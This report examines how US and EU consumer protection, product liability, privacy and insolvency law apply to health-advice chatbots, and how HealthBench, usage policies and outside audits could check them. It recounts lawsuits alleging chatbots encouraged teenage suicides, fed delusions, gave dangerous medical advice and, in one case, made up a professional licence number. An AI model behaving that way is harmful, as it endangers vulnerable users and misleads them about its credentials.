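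## Can consumer protection and liability law deal with harm after it happens?

Consumer protection and liability law apply to a chatbot without a regulator first having to establish what it is for, as device law requires, or a licensing board having to establish that it practises a profession. A company breaks consumer protection law if it misleads its customers or treats them unfairly, and it may owe compensation if a defective product or careless conduct injures someone. These rules cover consumer products and services generally, so OpenAI gains little here from saying that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis.

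### The FTC's powers

The Federal Trade Commission, which acted against DoNotPay, enforces the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, customers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

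Suppose a chatbot tells a man with a sudden headache to lie down, and he dies of a brain haemorrhage. The FTC could call this deceptive only if it found a misleading claim or omission. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as its best model for health questions, and the FTC expects companies to have scientific evidence for health claims, but OpenAI could point to its HealthBench scores. The FTC could instead argue that the practice was unfair, which doesn't require a misleading claim. The company would reply that the man could have called a doctor and that millions of other people get useful answers. The FTC would then need to know how often the advice helps and how often it harms, and no one has measured either.

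The FTC also can't normally fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It usually has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

In September 2025 the FTC used another power, known as 6(b), which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they evaluate the safety of their companion chatbots, limit harm to children and teenagers, and tell users and parents about risks. The orders also covered product features, user engagement and internal governance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), which notes that 6(b) studies often take years. The FTC does not seem to have published a report yet.

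The inquiry is about companionship, and mainly about children, so it may reveal little about adults who ask whether their chest pain is serious. In December 2025 the FTC also cancelled its own earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, citing the administration's AI policy.

### State lawsuits

Every state has its own version of the federal ban, and state attorneys general have been more active than the FTC. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. In June, Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI, which also names its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. According to EPIC, a privacy group, Florida wants the court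 to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, restrict its collection of children's data and declare its marketing a public nuisance.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, with the same lawyers and many identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states also say it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, so the suits cover high-stakes advice more directly than the FTC's inquiry does. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*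 (2026).

Like Pennsylvania's medical board, these states don't have to prove that anyone was injured. Their difficulty is that OpenAI's claims are vague. Courts generally treat loose praise such as "reliable" as ordinary sales talk, and OpenAI also tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The states would have a stronger case if internal documents showed that the company knew of a specific danger and advertised the opposite.

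Large settlements are possible. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the eight suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety on its social networks. But that settlement took years of litigation, and states may settle for changes that protect children without addressing the quality of medical advice.

### Is a chatbot a product?

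A person harmed by a chatbot can sue the company for negligence, which requires showing that it failed to take reasonable care. They can also sue under product liability law, which in many states doesn't require proof of carelessness if the product was defective. In a product liability case, the court decides whether the chatbot is a product, whether its design was defective, whether the company gave an adequate warning, and whether the defect or inadequate warning caused the harm.

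American courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In the 1991 case *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished the book from flight charts, whose publishers other courts had held liable for crashes, because a chart is a technical tool, like a compass. A chatbot resembles both, because it communicates ideas in words but people use it as a tool to get an answer about their own case.

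The most important chatbot ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, an account by the family's lawyers, he had formed an intense attachment to characters on the Character.AI app, which did not activate meaningful safeguards when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

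In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She ruled that the app is a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The law firm Winston & Strawn reads the decision the same way. Under this ruling, a missing age check would count as a defect, but an offensive opinion from a character would not.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this distinction "completely nonsensical" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That criticism applies strongly to health advice. "Lie down in a dark room" is an expression, so a claim about that sentence looks like the mushroom case. But the same event can also be described as a design fault, because the maker released a chatbot that often gives advice before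 asking how quickly the pain came on. Lawyers will presumably describe medical errors as design faults, and judges will have to decide how far to accept that.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether product liability will extend to language models. Negligence claims avoid this problem because they don't require a product. In *Garcia*, a Florida judge found that releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk of harm that the companies could control, which was enough to establish a duty of care at that stage. But *Garcia* is weak authority because it is one trial judge's decision, made before any evidence, and other judges don't have to follow it.

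### Defective designs and inadequate warnings

States use two main tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under the other, a court weighs the design's risks against its benefits and usually asks whether a safer alternative was practical.

Plaintiffs can find some evidence of safer alternatives in the research on chatbots. Google's SymptomAI was more accurate when it interviewed users, and a short instruction to ask questions first stopped premature advice in Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues' small test. It is hard for a company to call a one-line instruction impractical. But in CARE-BENCH, a similar instruction made GPT-5.5 send more people to a professional unnecessarily, even as it missed fewer urgent cases, so a company could argue that its original design was a reasonable balance.

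Even a well-designed product can be defective if it lacks an adequate warning. In *Garcia*, the judge let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Sewell's mother said she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers. Eric Goldman's blog points out that she was not the user, so it is unclear whether she would have seen a warning inside the app.

A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may not be enough, because a warning normally has to identify the danger and reach people when they can act on it. For the man with the headache, an adequate warning would be closer to "sudden severe headaches can be an emergency, and I may fail to recognise one". A company would be better off having the chatbot ask whether the headache came on suddenly than adding that warning.

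OpenAI has argued in another case that it had no duty to warn. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned. That defence is weaker when users describe their own symptoms, because they have then given the chatbot the relevant facts.

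### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's fault. This is hard to prove for advice, because people also make bad decisions without it. In the Oxford trial, most people in the control group also chose the wrong level of care.

Suppose that out of 100 people with a dangerous symptom, 50 would choose the wrong care on their own, and 60 choose it after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot has caused ten extra mistakes. If all 60 sue with only these figures as evidence, each can show a one in six chance that the chatbot caused their mistake, but a court requires more than one in two. All 60 would lose, including the ten whom the chatbot harmed. Statistics alone could satisfy the court only if the chatbot more than doubled the rate of mistakes, which is impossible when more than half of people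 already choose wrongly.

Plaintiffs therefore need evidence about themselves. Chatbot users have an unusually good source of it, because the company's log or their own account may hold the whole conversation. Someone who typed "I'm about to go to A&E" and then stayed at home on the chatbot's advice has a strong case, unlike someone who asked a vague question and went to bed.

A patient also has to show that earlier care would have changed the outcome. For a burst blood vessel, this may depend on how much it had bled by the time the chatbot replied. Scott Winters, who blames ChatGPT for the clot in his lung, has records of its advice. He will still have to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor, and that a doctor would have prevented the clot.

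In cases about suicide, a defendant can point to other possible causes in the person's life. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the 16-year-old died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded that he had told the chatbot of recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The second point helps OpenAI less than it may appear, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still encourage a suicide plan. A jury would therefore have to read the whole chat history.

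### Where the lawsuits stand

More suits followed Raine's. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court combined twelve of them, from San Francisco and Los Angeles, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so that one court can handle the shared questions. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' summary of eight of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of the eight involve minors. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) treats the order as a sign that AI litigation has moved from isolated complaints to large-scale product cases.

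In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. In two of them, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT led them into psychosis. The third concerns the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who by his family's account had no history of mental illness. This matters for causation because OpenAI could not point to earlier suicidal thoughts, as it did with Raine.

| Case | Allegation | Latest known step |
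|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Characters encouraged a teenager's suicide | Most claims survived in May 2025; settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | ChatGPT contributed to suicides and delusions | Coordinated in February 2026; no verdict found |
| Soelberg estate's federal suit | ChatGPT fed delusions before a murder-suicide | Judge let it continue alongside a state case in April 2026 |
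| Florida State University suit | ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss it |
| Florida and eight other states | OpenAI made deceptive claims of safety | Filed in June and October 2026; no ruling found |

The Florida court dismissed *Garcia* after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits at the same time (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The settlements may have been good for the families, but they meant that no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling that it was a product.

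The federal suit over the murder-suicide shows how slowly these cases can move. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the similar state case. Courthouse News reported that he refused and accused the company of "repeatedly" misstating the law, but the dispute was only about which court should hear the claims. Products also change while cases are pending. Many of the coordinated cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a verdict in those cases would be about a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose.

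### Does Section 230 protect chatbots?

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people rarely win lawsuits against American websites over what users post. If a forum user says that a stiff neck and a headache are nothing to worry about, the forum is not liable.

Section 230's protection does not extend to anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. A language model writes its own sentences, so the better reading is that its maker is at least partly responsible for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and the law's two original sponsors have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss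 *Garcia*, but OpenAI reportedly raised it in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit.

A company could argue that the model only rearranges text that other people wrote. This argument is weak for an answer about one user's symptoms, because no website contains that answer. It is stronger when a chatbot accurately quotes a named web page, like a search engine showing an extract. A single reply can include both kinds of text. Similarly, Character Technologies might have immunity for the user's description of Emilie but not for the licence number that its own model made up.

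No court seems to have decided how Section 230 applies to a chatbot's medical advice. If Congress or the Supreme Court extended its immunity to such advice, most of the private lawsuits described here and many of the state claims would probably fail.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or over the internet, and its preamble lists AI systems as an example. American judges are still arguing about whether software is a product. The new rules, which member states must write into their own law, cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Because developers replace their models every few months, most chatbots should come under the new rules fairly soon.

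A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every care, and its terms of use can't exclude that liability. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, including foreseeable misuse. This is much broader than "intended purpose" in EU device law, so a manufacturer that says its product does not diagnose may still be liable if it could foresee that people would ask for a diagnosis.

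The directive also makes causation easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The company may then try to disprove them. This would help someone who can't find out how a model works. It would help less with the Oxford problem, where the uncertainty is about what the patient would have done.

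The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A tenant who loses a claim or a saver who gives up a good pension because of bad advice would get no compensation under it. American product liability law has a similar limit.

The other limit is that the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice took that position in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot company will probably argue that its answers are information too. The counterargument is that a chatbot's mistake is a malfunction of the software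 itself, whereas a newspaper only prints a columnist's mistake. That seems the stronger view, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU.

### Who protects health data?

In the United States, whether health information is confidential by law depends on who receives it, though people often assume that anything they tell a health service is protected. HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers, billing clearinghouses and the contractors that handle data for them. It does not bind a chatbot company that deals directly with the public. If a patient has a hospital send records to an app of their choice, HIPAA protects the hospital's copy but usually not the app's.

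The FTC fills part of the gap. If OpenAI promises not to train its main models on health conversations and then trains on them anyway, that is deceptive. The agency's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires companies outside HIPAA that hold personal health records to tell customers when their data is disclosed without permission. In 2023 the FTC used the rule against GoodRx, a discount service for medicines that had shared users' data with advertisers, and GoodRx paid $1.5 million. ChatGPT Health may well fall under this rule because it combines records from several sources for the user. The rule is harder to apply to an ordinary chat into which someone has pasted a blood test result.

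Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, requires consent for many uses of health data and lets residents sue. People in states without such a law have to rely mostly on the company's privacy policy, as 23andMe's customers did. Europeans have more protection because EU law treats health data as a special category no matter who holds it.

Users have begun to sue over privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting outside companies review conversations without consent. Batt (2026), in *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis*, describes another suit alleging that Perplexity, Meta and Google disclosed chatbot transcripts for targeted advertising. The plaintiff dropped it, so no court examined the allegation. Privacy suits have an advantage over suits about bad advice because the disclosure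 itself is the harm, so the plaintiff does not have to prove what the user would have done otherwise.

### When the company runs out of money

A successful lawsuit can recover only what the defendant is able to pay. Character Technologies, which Futurism reported was once valued at over $1 billion, had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy in October. Disney made an opening offer of $20 million for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company mainly blamed the cost of developing its platform, but in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it also cited "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

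The company said the winning bid at auction was over $32 million. If the bid is close to $32 million and the debts are close to $50 million, creditors would receive at most 64 cents on the dollar, before legal fees. Lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first. People with injury claims generally share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, and new claims would shrink everyone's portion. The terms of the January settlements are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the families had received all their money before the filing.

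A buyer in this type of sale usually takes the assets without the old company's debts, so someone harmed by a character in 2025 may be unable to recover damages from the platform's new owner. Users' data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

Insurance could close some of this gap, as it does for doctors. But no general law requires a chatbot company to carry it, and in 2026 American insurers began using standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

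In the *Garcia* case, the judge also let claims against Google proceed, on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app, since Character.AI's founders built the original model at Google and the app ran on Google's cloud. Eric Goldman's blog warns that this could make any developer liable when another company builds on its model, and that developers might then refuse to share their models. But this liability could help patients, because many health apps come from small firms that use a much richer company's model. If an app gives fatal advice and the firm then goes out of business, the model's developer may be the only one left who can pay.

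## What can developers and health services do without waiting for new law?

Lawsuits against chatbot makers take years, and the FDA has only begun to ask how it should regulate generative AI. In the meantime, a developer can change a chatbot overnight, and a health service can offer patients a better alternative.

### Usage policies

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI published an updated usage policy that barred customers from using its products for "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was involved, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. The betting company Kalshi then announced on social media that ChatGPT would no longer give health or legal advice. According to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air*, Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that this was untrue and "model behavior remains unchanged". Ten weeks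 later the company launched ChatGPT Health, which discusses users' own test results and advises them on diet and exercise.

OpenAI could offer the product without breaking the policy because the policy bound its customers, not OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treats the wording as a way to move responsibility onto users. Under a literal reading of the policy, a man who asked ChatGPT whether his headache could wait was breaking the rules, which would help OpenAI in a legal dispute more than it would help him.

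OpenAI has since narrowed the rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people such advice without a licensed professional. Customers also may not imply that an AI holds professional credentials, or automate high-stakes medical, legal or financial decisions without human review. Asking about one's own symptoms no longer seems to break the rule, but selling an AI GP built on OpenAI's model does. OpenAI can cut off such a firm much faster than a licensing board could sue it.

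The rule still doesn't cover ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to partners. It rewrote the rule about a year after publishing it, so patients can't count on the rule lasting.

### What does HealthBench measure?

OpenAI evaluates the model behind ChatGPT Health with HealthBench, a benchmark it published in 2025. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria (*Medmarks*, 2026). The criteria came from 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). The model being tested writes the next reply, and a second model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the share of the available points that the reply earns.

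A hypothetical set of criteria for the sudden headache gives 10 points for telling the man to go to hospital now, 6 for explaining the danger signs and 4 for using plain language. A reply that explains the danger signs in plain language but tells him to ring his GP in the morning scores 10 out of 20. That advice could kill him, but its score would hardly change an average over 5,000 conversations.

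HealthBench includes a subset of 3,671 conversations with 34 criteria that several physicians agreed on, covering critical behaviour such as emergency referrals. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that average scores had doubled within a year, but worst-case scores were a third lower, and early models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing facts.

Some outside experts welcomed the benchmark, including Nigam Shah of Stanford, who works on a rival one. He told Fierce Healthcare that grading replies against physicians' criteria was "a very good way to do such evaluations". *GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians wrote and weighted the criteria by hand, without formally linking them to medical evidence.

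That objection now looks fairly weak. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes, compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians, with medical guidelines. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted only 28. But a language model did most of the checking, and the researchers estimated the supported share at 86% after allowing for its errors.

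Disagreement among doctors is harder to fix. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined physicians' judgments of whether replies met the criteria. Differences between physicians and between criteria left about 82% of the variation unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of this came from individual doctors being inconsistent.

The test's biggest omission is the patient. A language model wrote most of the conversations, and the test ends when the chatbot replies, so it doesn't measure whether a frightened person would understand the reply or act on it, which is where the Oxford participants went wrong.

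OpenAI also wrote the test, sells the models being tested and supplies the grader. *MDIA* (2026) warns of this conflict of interest and calls such benchmarks "technical proxies" that cannot replace clinical trials. But OpenAI published the test, so others can check its scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* package lets anyone run it with a different grader, although the default grader is another OpenAI model.

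A drawback of publishing test questions is that developers can train their models on them. Graders may also favour replies of a certain length, and HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for this, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). A company could provide more convincing evidence by letting outsiders keep a secret set of test emergencies and by publishing how often its chatbot missed one in repeated attempts.

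### Asking first and passing emergencies on

A chatbot could ask about danger signs before it gives any advice, as Finland's Omaolo symptom checker already does. When someone starts a health conversation in ordinary ChatGPT, it suggests moving to ChatGPT Health, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The software that recognises a health question could also trigger a few fixed questions, such as those a GP would ask about a headache. One alarming answer would bring up the emergency number.

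In this design, fixed rules decide what counts as an emergency and the language model handles the rest of the conversation, much as UpDoc seems to divide the work for insulin. It would not catch everything. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies without fixed rules, but the asthma attack it missed looked mild, so the questions would have to cover cases like that too. The software also has to recognise that the conversation is about health. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health did not switch on when people asked about somebody else. If the rules were too cautious, users would learn to ignore them, as some users of symptom checkers did.

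Some people need to talk to a person more than they need another question from a chatbot. *A New Mental Health Rx?* (McKay, 2025) reports that advisers at the FDA's November 2025 meeting on mental health chatbots suggested a one-tap button to reach a real person, limits on how long patients could use the product, and clear labels saying it is not human. A developer could add the button quickly, but someone has to answer. Crisis lines and ambulance services already exist for the clearest emergencies. A person with a worrying but unclear symptom needs a nurse or doctor, whom a software company can provide only by hiring one or making an agreement with a health service.

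### Do warnings change what people do?

No trial seems to have tested whether a disclaimer makes chatbot users more likely to see a doctor. The closest evidence is a 2024 experiment led by Sunnie Kim with colleagues at Microsoft, in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

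The results may not carry over to patients, because the participants were not worried about their own health. But the findings suggest that doubt about a particular answer works better than a general notice, which is even more impersonal than "It's not clear". Doubt helps only when the chatbot expresses it about answers that are likely to be wrong. If it sounded unsure while correctly telling someone to go to hospital, the person might stay at home.

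Developers have also been dropping warnings. A 2025 analysis led by Sonali Sharma at Stanford found that 26% of language models' replies to medical questions contained a disclaimer in 2022, compared with about 1% in 2025. No rule required companies to show that removing the warnings was safe. Removing them may have done little harm if people were ignoring them, and some users probably found them annoying.

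Marketing can work against a disclaimer. In the same announcement that ruled out diagnosis and treatment, OpenAI promised "support that people can trust".

### What could outsiders check?

Three kinds of outside check would each fill a different gap in what companies publish.

| Check | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | How often a chatbot fails on set cases | Most of what happens in real use | Apparently nobody for consumer health advice; universities test products after release |
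| Researcher access to conversations | What people type and what reply they get | What happened to them afterwards | Companies study their own logs; academics rely on volunteers |
| Public incident reporting | Rare, serious failures and repeated ones | How common the failures are | The FDA for medical devices; charities, journalists and some states for chatbots |

**Testing before release.** Academic audits arrive late. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues asked five chatbots about subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines and stem cells. Experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026). The study came out in April 2026, fourteen months later, and by then all five products had changed. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots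 provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* lists them as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Because the team chose difficult subjects, the 49.6% figure is not the error rate for ordinary questions.

If companies gave outside testers a new model a few weeks before release, the results could appear while people were still using it. OpenAI's terms currently discourage some of this testing. They ban "unsolicited safety testing" but allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", and a researcher who wants to send ChatGPT Health a series of test messages expressing suicidal thoughts can't easily tell which applies. A written exemption for health researchers would cost OpenAI almost nothing.

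Developers could give outside researchers access to chatbot logs. Logs are the best evidence of which facts people leave out, and they could show how often a chatbot asks for them. Microsoft staff analysed the company's Copilot logs, but outsiders such as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had to pay volunteers for their chat histories.

ChatGPT Health could go further because some users have connected their medical records. With their consent, researchers could compare the chatbot's advice with the diagnosis a hospital made the following day. This would provide some of the feedback that a GP gets from a hospital's letter. People who connect their records are probably more organised, and perhaps better insured, than other users. But no other source links a chatbot's advice so directly to what was wrong with the patient.

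The obvious drawback is the risk to privacy. Epstein Becker Green notes that data held by these companies can be subpoenaed or breached. Thomas Maddox, one of the FDA's advisers, wanted records of therapy chats to stay with doctors or researchers, because technology companies have different incentives. An independent body could hold the data and let approved researchers analyse it without taking copies. No AI company seems to offer such a scheme for health conversations.

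Unlike medical device makers, chatbot makers have no duty to report incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects cases mostly from the news, so it will rarely include those that reporters never hear about, such as someone who stayed at home with a heart attack on a chatbot's advice. Companies could publish the serious complaints they receive and what they changed in response.

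Readers would also need to know how many people use each product. If one chatbot has 40 reported incidents among 100 million users and another has 10 among 10 million, the second has fewer reports but 2.5 times as many per user. A company that made complaining easy would also look worse than one that hid its complaint form, which gives companies a good reason not to be the first to publish.

### Health services' own tools

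A health service could offer a validated tool instead of warning people off chatbots, because a warning does little for someone who can't get an appointment. It is better placed than a software company to do this because it employs people who can take over when the tool's answer is uncertain, and it can find out what happened to the patient.

Britain's NHS 111 online gives such advice through fixed questions. In July 2025 the government promised that by 2028 the NHS App would offer instant advice on non-urgent problems through a tool called My NHS GP. Some GP practices have acted sooner. At the Groves Medical Centre in south-west London, software from Rapid Health assesses patients' online requests and offers appointments according to urgency. The company reported that the average wait for a routine appointment fell from 11 days to 3. The shorter wait benefits patients, but these figures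 don't show how often the software misjudges an urgent case.

American agencies are testing AI tools that take on more of the doctor's role, according to KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026). One example, the FDA's TEMPO pilot, needed no new law because the agency is using its enforcement discretion to waive premarket authorisation. The pilot covers patients in ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for chronic conditions, and the tools' makers send the FDA data on how those patients fare.

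FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out the conditions:

- The maker must be based in the United States, and a clinician must supervise the treatment.
- The patient must have a condition in one of four groups, which include diabetes, chronic muscle or joint pain, and depression or anxiety.
- The device must not pose a potential for serious risk.
- The maker may have to report harms and progress at intervals such as every six months, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorisation eventually.

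The FDA plans to take about ten makers in each group, roughly forty in all. The first, Dexcom, joined in July 2026. Its programme combines glucose readings with AI-generated guidance, according to the FDA. Limbic's voice therapist joined later.

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses. The agency may also waive its rules on informed consent and ethics review, so developers and health services may need to tell patients more clearly than usual that they are helping to test a product.

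The data will be useful but may not show that a device caused an improvement, because many people with depression get better with time. The FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its list does not include a comparison group. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told the agency's advisers that too many studies compare a mental health chatbot with nothing. He suggested comparing it with a mindfulness app or with a chatbot that talks about the weather.

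ChatGPT in its present form could not join the TEMPO pilot, because no clinician supervises its users and advice about chest pain would surely count as a serious risk. A similar arrangement could still suit it, with OpenAI agreeing to report harms and collect data on outcomes in return for time to gather evidence, but the company has little reason to ask for one.

### America.gov

The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It answers questions using official sources and was built partly with Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*. At launch it was not connected to federal agencies' services, so it could explain a benefit but not process a claim.

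In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong. One person's 37 questions can't establish an error rate, and accurate facts about vaccines would not prove that the chatbot can judge how urgent a headache is.

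Limiting a chatbot to official sources stops it from making up some answers, but it still repeats any mistakes in those sources. America.gov's health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines. In November 2025 one of those agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, changed its website to call the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", although large studies have found no link.

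Political pressure is another risk. The America.gov chatbot at first contradicted President Trump about the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Nobody has shown that officials altered its health answers, but they could do so just as quickly.

An earlier federal site, realfood.gov, sent people with nutrition questions to Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, and the official web address made an unvalidated tool look approved. The agencies involved would not say what safeguards ensured accurate answers, according to IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options*.

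### Reaching people where they already ask

Even a good public tool may attract few users, as health care providers' own chatbots have so far. It would take years to build and would have to compete with an app that people already have open for other reasons.

A faster approach would be to put the validated tool inside the popular chatbot. ChatGPT Health already connects to outside apps such as MyFitnessPal, so a health service could add its triage questions the same way, along with a button to reach a nurse. The man with the headache would type his question into ChatGPT, and the health service's tool would take over. OpenAI announced that apps in ChatGPT Health must meet its privacy and security requirements, but it did not mention any test of medical accuracy, so the health service would have to supply evidence of accuracy itself.

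OpenAI might hesitate to send its users elsewhere, and a health service might worry about thousands of extra calls from people who only have a cold. The service could start with a few dangerous symptoms in one region and compare hospital records there with those elsewhere. Its contract with OpenAI would need to settle who pays for mistakes and how much notice OpenAI must give before changing the model or removing the tool.
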